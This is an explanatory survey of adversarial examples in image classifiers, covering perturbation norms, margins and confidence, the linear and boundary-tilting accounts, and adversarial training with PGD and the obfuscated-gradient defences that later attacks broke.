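# Why image classifiers remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations: the theory of perturbation size and confidence

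## Perturbations that change the answer and perturbations that leave confidence unchanged

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures and usually label new pictures of the same kind correctly. But they can get a picture wrong after an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change chosen to make the classifier wrong while the true label stays the same. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known about this effect in neural networks since 2013, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far behind human vision after a decade of work on defences.

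Classifiers can also make the opposite, less familiar mistake. An image can change so much that anyone would label it differently, while the classifier keeps the old label and stays as confident as before. Much of the theory concerns how these two failures are connected.

### How a picture becomes a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. If each number runs from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, is a point in 150,528 dimensions. The cube contains every possible picture of its size, and nearly all of them look like television static. The CIFAR-10 cube is also large. Salvatore and colleagues note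 that two random points in it have an expected squared distance of 512, so they typically lie about 22.6 apart.

The network turns the point into one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a three-class network gives a picture the scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The label is the class with the largest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 93.6%. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, here 3.

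A perturbation that lowers the cat score by 1.6 and raises the dog score by 1.6 makes the network answer "dog" with a confidence of about 53%, while cat drops to 43%. Real networks often have higher confidence than this in their correct answers. On CIFAR-10 test images that they label correctly, standard networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, according to Salvatore and colleagues, while networks trained to resist perturbations have a confidence of 60% to 70%.

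A network like this is a discriminative classifier: it learns the probability of each label given the image, but not how likely the image itself is. A generative classifier learns how likely the image is under each label and compares those likelihoods, usually after weighting them by how common each label is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the wider contrast as one between learning a map from inputs to labels and learning how probability is distributed over the space of inputs. The difference matters most for strange inputs, such as an image of static. A generative classifier can in principle assign such an image a low likelihood under every label. A discriminative classifier with a softmax output still has to divide 100% among cat, dog and truck, because softmax probabilities always sum to one.

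### Margins, distances and budgets

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. A large margin does not necessarily mean that an input is far from the boundary, because the margin is a difference between scores, not a distance between images.

A two-class linear classifier shows how confidence relates to distance from the decision boundary. It computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign. The Euclidean distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. An output of 3 puts the image 0.1 from the boundary if w has length 30, and 10 from the boundary if w has length 0.3. The same formula holds approximately for a neural network near a given image, with the gradient (the vector of rates at which the output changes with each pixel value) in place of w.

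Confidence doesn't determine the distance to the boundary either. Multiplying all three scores in the cat example by ten raises the margin from 3 to 30 and makes the confidence indistinguishable from 100%, but the boundary doesn't move, because scores that tied before still tie. Some texts, including *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), use "margin" for the distance to the boundary, so a theorem about the margin may concern either quantity. From here on, margin means the gap between scores.

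Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a rule called a norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest size a test allows in the chosen norm. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity, or eight brightness steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. Even a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by this amount has an l2 length of only 1.74, compared with a distance of 22.6 between two random points.

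Norms are easy to compute and give everyone the same answer, but they are a crude guide to what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, producing an image at an l2 distance of 19 from the original. When they instead added random noise of the same l2 norm to the original, the bird was still visible.

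Once a norm and a budget are chosen, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a classifier gives the correct label at every point within the budget. It covers only natural images and the points near them, so the classifier's behavior on random noise far from any natural image doesn't affect it. The 2017 paper *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* argues that this restriction captures the intuition behind the problem better than a requirement on every point in space would.

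Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional region, so testers run attacks, which are algorithms that search the region for a point the classifier gets wrong. They then count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the search may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. Zhao warns that a search can fail because it is weak or because the network's gradients are misleading. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no point within some distance changes the label.

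### Four cases

A changed answer may be correct if the true label changed too, but datasets supply true labels only for the original images. Theorists therefore assume a labelling oracle, a function that gives any possible image the label people would give it, or "none of these" if the image is nonsense. Petersen and Zech use a photograph of a panda to show why the oracle must also label images outside the data distribution. Adding faint noise to the photograph produces an image that is no longer a photograph, and so falls outside the distribution the classifier learned from, but that a person would still call a panda.

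Starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly, there are four possibilities.

| | The classifier's answer stays | The classifier's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The true label stays** | Correct behaviour: a panda with faint noise is still "panda" | Adversarial perturbation: a panda with faint noise becomes "wombat" |
| **The true label changes** | Invariance-based adversarial example: a "3" redrawn as a "5" is still "3" | Correct behaviour: a "3" redrawn as a "5" becomes "5" |

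The bottom right cell is correct only if the classifier's new answer matches the new label, so calling the redrawn digit "8" is also an error.

Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Their formal definition also limits the size of the perturbation in invariance-based examples. Without that limit, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could start with a picture of a 3, find any ordinary picture of an 8 that the classifier labels a 3, and count the whole difference between the two pictures as the perturbation.

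Confidence-preserving perturbations, which leave both the label and the confidence nearly unchanged, all fall in the left-hand column. In the top row they are harmless and even desirable, since a classifier should ignore faint noise. In the bottom row they expose an error, because the true label has changed. The classifier's output cannot distinguish the rows, since the confidence is the same in both, so telling them apart requires the oracle. The left-hand column also contains perturbations that change the confidence but not the answer, such as one that lowers the cat picture's confidence from 93.6% to 55% while cat still ranks first.

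### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Papers differ in what they mean by "adversarial example", and many leave the definition implicit. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the usage into three definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. In these definitions, h is the classifier, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed input, which must lie within the budget.

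- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier gives a different answer from before.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the perturbed input.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the label of the original input.

Prediction change, corrupted instance and error region coincide under two assumptions, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x), which makes prediction change equivalent to corrupted instance. Truth proximity means that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, so c(x′) = c(x), which makes corrupted instance equivalent to error region. Both assumptions hold nearly all the time for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation budget, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues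 (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the three as nearly equivalent in practice.

Redrawing the 3 as a 5 breaks truth proximity, so the definitions can disagree. If the classifier still answers "3", its prediction is unchanged and matches the original's true label. The redrawn image is therefore not an adversarial example under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions, but it is one under the error-region definition, because the answer is now wrong. If the classifier correctly answers "5", the image counts as an adversarial example under the first two definitions even though there is no error. A classifier that always agrees with the true label has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition but can have many under the other two.

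Diochnos and colleagues calculated how large the disagreement can get in a setting simple enough to analyze exactly. Inputs are random strings of bits. The true label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise, and the classifier has learned a rule of the same form, possibly about the wrong bits. Robustness is the average number of bits an attacker must flip. Under the prediction-change definition, robustness equals half the number of bits in the learned rule, plus a negligible term. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter rule.

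If the learned rule requires 100 bits to be on and the true rule requires only 5, robustness is 50 flips under the prediction-change definition and at most 6 under the error-region definition. The learned rule almost always outputs "no" on a random string, and an attacker has to switch on about 50 bits to change that to "yes". To produce an error, the attacker only has to switch on the few missing bits of the true rule, which makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". The classifier looks very robust under prediction change because its output stays the same even when the true label changes.

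This is a strong argument for the error-region definition, and the paper that makes it recommends that definition as the default. But the definition requires c(x′), the true label of an image that nobody has labelled. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes this point and settles for the corrupted-instance definition. Standard tests of robust accuracy do the same. They compare the classifier's answer with the original image's label and assume that perturbations within the budget leave that label valid. This assumption holds for a given image as long as the budget is smaller than the smallest perturbation that would change the true label. Finding that smallest perturbation takes human judgement, and its size differs from one image to the next.

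### Sensitive in one direction, insensitive in the others

Perturbations that change the answer and perturbations that preserve confidence also differ in direction. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows why. If the confidence in one label stays constant along a path through the space of images, its rate of change along that path is zero. By the chain rule, that rate equals the inner product of the confidence's gradient with the direction of travel, so the path is perpendicular to the gradient at every point. Most attacks move largely along the gradient, where the output changes fastest. Wherever the gradient is not zero, a CIFAR-10 image has one gradient direction and 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to it.

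This holds only locally. The surface of equal confidence can curve, so a long straight step in a perpendicular direction will usually leave it. The calculation applies to any smooth function, including the confidence of an ideal classifier, so it doesn't reveal a defect. To a first approximation, nearly all sufficiently small changes to a picture leave any smooth classifier's confidence unchanged. Whether this is a problem depends on which changes these are and how far they can take the picture from the original.

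Current networks make both kinds of error, and the theories try to explain why. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is 0%, so a nearly invisible change can make it mislabel any of the test images. Balasubramanian and colleagues gradually changed a picture of a goose into one that people see as a Scottish terrier, while another standard network remained highly confident that it showed a goose. Defences have mostly targeted the first kind of error, and the usual measure of robustness does little to encourage work on the second. It counts a correctly labelled image as a success if the classifier never changes its answer within the budget, even if the budget is large enough to include pictures of something else. Tramèr and colleagues show that when the norm does not match human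 judgement, reducing the first kind of error can increase the second.

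## 2013 to 2016: the first findings and the linear explanation

Image classifiers can give different answers for two nearly identical images, and they can label a meaningless image with high confidence. The first reports of these two effects appeared about a year apart. Most researchers then adopted an explanation based on the arithmetic of linear classifiers, where both effects are easy to calculate.

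### Nearly identical images with different labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest l2 length such that the network gives x + r that label and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label, which falls as the probability of that label rises. They adjusted the weighting until they found a small perturbation that worked.

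The search for adversarial perturbations succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Pixel values typically changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than perturbations chosen to cause them. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, chosen perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

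The perturbations also carried over from one network to another, even when the two were trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Perturbations made for the first network and enlarged to a size of 0.1 fooled the second on 43% of test images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

Their first guess was that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would then almost never contain one, yet there would be one near every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this analogy into a classifier. It labels a number "+" if the number is positive and irrational or negative and rational, and "−" otherwise. A number drawn at random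 is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier separates positive from negative numbers perfectly in any random test, even though it makes errors arbitrarily close to every number. But Tanay and Griffin point out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on each AlexNet layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer's output can change per unit change in its input. The product of the bounds for the eight layers with learned weights is about 790,000. This product is too large to rule out adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

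### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network labels with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes images at random and keeps the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. In one version, the pixels changed independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, an evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. They also tried gradient ascent, which alters an image step by step in the direction that most quickly raises the probability of a chosen class.

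The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. Instead, within 50 generations, both versions of the algorithm produced images that looked nothing like digits but that an MNIST network classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. For the regular patterns, the median was 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural images. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

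Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that discriminative training causes the misplaced confidence. A discriminative classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part real baseball pictures occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even if it is far from any training image. A generative model could lower its confidence when the image itself is unlikely, but the researchers could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

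They tried retraining with the fooling images as an additional class. On MNIST, after 15 rounds, evolution still produced images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. Part of that drop came from the network learning to detect the image generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar generator into the new class.

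Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found some evidence against the generative remedy. They attacked a generative model with an error rate of only 0.88% on MNIST, and small perturbations raised its error rate to 97.5%. Being generative is therefore not enough to resist adversarial perturbations. But this test used small changes to real digits, so it leaves open whether a generative model could reject images that look like nothing at all.

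### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that networks were vulnerable because they were too nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued instead that the cause was linearity. Designers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to make them vulnerable to small perturbations.

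Suppose a classifier's score is w·x + b, and an attacker may change each of the n pixel values by at most epsilon. Adding a perturbation r to the image changes the score by w·r. The attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full epsilon, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by epsilon·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. This rise grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than epsilon.

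The same reasoning gives a quick attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image, then shifts each pixel by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign. If networks were highly nonlinear, such a crude step should often fail. With an epsilon of 0.25, it caused an MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of test digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On ImageNet, an epsilon of 0.007 changed the label of a photograph without visibly altering it.

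The linear account also explains why perturbations carry over between networks. Any perturbation whose direction has a positive inner product with the gradient of the loss will work if it is large enough, so networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share many adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier adversarial images made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near particular points, matched the deep network's wrong label in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

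An RBF network attacked directly misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. This supports the idea that linearity causes confident errors. RBF networks weren't a practical defence, though, because RBF units generalise poorly and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were difficult to train.

### The shortest step across a flat boundary

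We can calculate the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score for an image x. A perturbation r moves x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, when w·r = −f(x).

For the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. So r must have a length of at least f(x)/‖w‖₂, which confirms the distance formula given earlier. The perturbation r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which points in the opposite direction to w, has exactly this length.

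For the l-infinity norm, the corresponding inequality is |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖r‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. To reach the boundary, at least one value must therefore change by f(x)/‖w‖₁ or more. Changing every value by exactly this amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, reaches the boundary.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all the weights equal 1/√3072, or about 0.018, the vector w has length 1, and an image with a score of 1 is at an l2 distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights sum to √3072, or about 55.4, so the l-infinity distance is 1/55.4, or about 4.6/255. Darkening every pixel value by slightly more than 4.6 brightness steps therefore flips the label, and a change of that size is well within the usual budget of 8/255.

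A random direction is much less effective. A random step of length L changes the score by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of L/55.4. At a length of about 55, one standard deviation equals the distance to the boundary, and only about 16% of random steps cross it. A step that long would also push most pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, so the result would no longer be a valid image.

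Moving an image any distance along any of the 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to the weights leaves the confidence unchanged. The weights in this example are equal, so the score depends only on the total of all the pixel values. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into static keeps that total the same, so the classifier is exactly as confident in the static as in the photograph. Slightly darkening the whole picture lowers the total and changes the classifier's answer.

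Multiplying w and b by ten raises the confidence without moving the boundary, as with the three-class scores earlier. With two classes, the confidence in the current label is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), which rises from about 73% to 99.995%. A perturbation of 4.6/255 per pixel still reaches the boundary, and doubling it to 9.2/255 gives 99.995% confidence in the wrong label.

### How far the data can be from the boundary

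Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap in size between random and adversarial perturbations exists for every linear classifier. They calculated how large random perturbations can be if only a small fraction of them may change the label. In d dimensions, this size is the average distance to the decision boundary times √d, times a factor that depends only weakly on d. For a fraction of 1% and d = 3,072, their bounds put it at 17 to 38 times the average distance.

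They also derived an upper limit on the average distance itself. Suppose the two classes are equally common, b is zero and the classifier makes no errors. The average distance to the boundary is then half the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by ‖w‖₂. That difference equals w·(m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the mean images of the classes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average distance is at most

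½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂.

If the classifier makes errors, the limit rises by 2MR, where R is the error rate and M is the radius of a ball that contains all the data. This limit holds for every training method. If two classes have nearly the same mean image, every accurate linear classifier has its boundary close to the data.

Their example uses images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. The images with a vertical line are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values, but a tiny change in brightness changes its output. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a brightness offset of 0.05, the average distance from an image to this classifier's decision boundary is 0.1, and no error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance.

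A quadratic classifier, which uses products of pairs of pixel values, can detect the direction of the line. One such classifier has an average distance of 0.71 to its boundary whatever the brightness offset, and flipping its answer requires a visible change to the line. For quadratic classifiers without errors and with equally common classes, the upper limit is

2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖∗).

Here C₁ and C₂ contain the average products of each pair of pixel values in the two classes, ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K caps how lopsided the classifier may be between the two classes. The limit can be large even when the two classes have the same mean image.

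Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations arise when a classifier is not flexible enough for its task. This fits their examples, but an upper limit on robustness shows only that a robust quadratic classifier is possible. Deep networks are far more flexible than quadratic classifiers, and the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested in 2026 still had a robust accuracy of 0%. Flexibility may be necessary for robustness, but training a flexible network doesn't automatically make it robust.

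### Stable under noise, vulnerable to attack

Accuracy under heavy noise can make a classifier look safe. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that it is compatible with extreme vulnerability. Their first theorem concerns an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image. In n dimensions, the probability that the noise changes the label is at most

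½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For 3,072 dimensions and noise ten times as large as the distance to the boundary, this is about 1 in 10 million.

They then added a model of the data in which each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. Classification can be accurate even when ε is small and the balls overlap heavily, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, an instance of concentration of measure. Nearly every data point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about ε from it.

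With ε = 0.05 and data distributed uniformly in 196,608 dimensions (a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels), the classifier is almost perfectly accurate, but a chosen step of length 0.1 changes the predicted class of nearly every point. Random noise with a radius of 2.5 causes errors with a probability of at most about 2 in a billion. Sutton and colleagues extended the analysis to other data distributions and to boundaries that bend by a limited amount.

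The small gap between the data and the boundary hides the vulnerability from random-noise tests. In a variant where the two classes touch at the boundary, the error rate under random noise does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows, so a tester would notice the problem.

Their image experiments follow the same pattern. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. They attacked each image and, if the attack succeeded, tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the l2 size of the adversarial one. The table gives the results for test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the first three datasets.

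| Dataset | Images that the attack flipped | Of these, flipped by noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

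An image counts as flipped by noise if even one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed its label, so the share of perturbations that succeeded may be far lower than these figures.

Even so, the noise flipped far more CIFAR-10 images than the flat-boundary theorem allows if the attack found the shortest step. At ten times the attack's size, 2,000 attempts should flip at most about 1 image in 5,000, but they flipped 2 in 5. The attack may have missed shorter steps. For an image to have an even chance of flipping at that noise size, a flat boundary would have to be about 1.6 times closer than the distance the attack found. At five times the attack's size, it would have to be about 3.3 times closer. Alternatively, the boundaries may curve towards the images. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the boundaries directly.

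Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to find adversarial perturbations, and training with it is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. Sutton and colleagues found that training on large random perturbations barely improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

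### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear classifiers can be vulnerable but denied that linearity and high dimension explain it. They noted that the score w·x and the change w·r that an attacker can cause grow together as the number of pixels increases, so their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread evenly over the image.

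This is a good objection to the claim that more dimensions make adversarial perturbations smaller. The change per pixel in the worked example above is tiny partly because the l2 distance is assumed to be 1. If that distance grew with √n, the change per pixel would stay constant. The objection doesn't affect the gap between random and chosen perturbations, which is a ratio and still grows with √n.

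They also built a linear problem without adversarial perturbations. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. Moving an image towards the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further produces a genuine member of the other class.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance barely affects how the classifier labels real images, but it can bring the boundary very close to them. In one of their calculations, the data's variance is a million times smaller in the direction of the tilt than in the original direction, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the variance in the direction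 of the tilt were zero, the same tilt would change no labels and would bring every image about 6.3 times closer to the boundary.

They found that overfitting can cause such tilting. With strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting accidents of the training data), the weights of the linear classifier separating 3s from 7s resembled the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and the perturbations that fooled it were visible and made sense. With weak regularisation, the weights turned almost perpendicular to that difference, and the perturbations became smaller and looked like noise, much like those for deep networks.

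But regularisation worked only when the classifier used the raw pixels. After a standard preprocessing step that rescales all directions to equal variance, the best-performing regularised classifier had an error rate of 1.5% and adversarial perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸. Deep networks compute their own features, so the same remedy may fail for them. Tanay and Griffin presented the extension to deep networks only as a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) took up that hypothesis and conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt along directions of low variance.

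*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Read literally, the linear account implies that an image and its fast-gradient version are in the same region. The study found that they are in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear along the attack direction than along random ones. It concluded that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That conclusion holds for the literal version, but a function with many slight bends can still be close to a straight line overall, so many small changes could still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

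The linear account starts from a network's weights or gradient and derives what an attacker can do with them, but it doesn't explain why training makes the network so sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists adversarial perturbations, but that ordinary training doesn't favour such a function. The account is also incomplete for confidence-preserving perturbations, because it can't predict how far an image can be changed before a nonlinear network's confidence drops.

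## From 2017: adversarial training and the testing of defences

Ordinary training rewards correct answers only on the training images, so it doesn't penalise a network whose answers change when those images are altered slightly. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014, using their one-step fast gradient sign method as the attack. A version with a stronger attack followed in 2017 and is still the basis of the best-scoring defences. Many rival defences from the same period turned out to make errors harder to find without removing them.

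### Training on the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its true label, δ the perturbation and ε the budget. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each image, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

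If the worst loss around an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error, whatever method an attacker uses. The worst loss is hard to compute because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
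3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection. Do the same for values outside the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. From a random start at 103, three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If changes in other pixels flip the gradient's sign, the value moves down. The fast gradient sign method jumps straight from 100 to 108 or 92 using only the gradient at the original image, so it doesn't account for how the gradient changes along the way.

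Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch of images before updating the weights. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

To check how close PGD gets to the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD does. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. The linear account doesn't predict these, because a single step along that gradient leads away from them.

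The adversarially trained networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in the study. They also had to be much larger than networks that only classify unperturbed images well, which suggests that a robust decision boundary is more complicated.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD might still miss an isolated peak in the loss. A high loss also does not always mean an error. Suppose one perturbation leaves a ten-class network assigning 20% probability to the true label and about 9% to each of the others. The network still classifies the image correctly, with a loss (minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability) of 1.61. If another perturbation leaves 45% on the true label and 55% on a wrong one, the network misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would therefore select the first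 perturbation, even though it is harmless. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the trainer optimise different quantities.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A gradient attack can miss an error within the budget because the gradient doesn't lead to it. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of 32 evenly spaced levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the levels are only about eight brightness steps apart, so a perturbation of 8/255 can still push nearly every value to the next level. The decision boundary therefore stays about where it was, even though PGD has no gradient to follow towards it.

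A softmax can also hide the gradient. Multiplying the scores in the earlier cat example (5, 2 and 1) by 100 does not move the decision boundary, but it reduces the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻¹³⁰. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so it is stored as zero. The computed confidence is then exactly 100% and the computed gradient of the loss is exactly zero, so PGD fails even though the network is no more robust than before.

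Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They described three forms and found a way around each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the network's answer, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply be "no change".
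- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process the image through a long loop before classifying it. The attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, using a differentiable function that generates such images.

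They then tested all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but came without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Without added adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 0% for four of the seven, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the last, a defence for MNIST.

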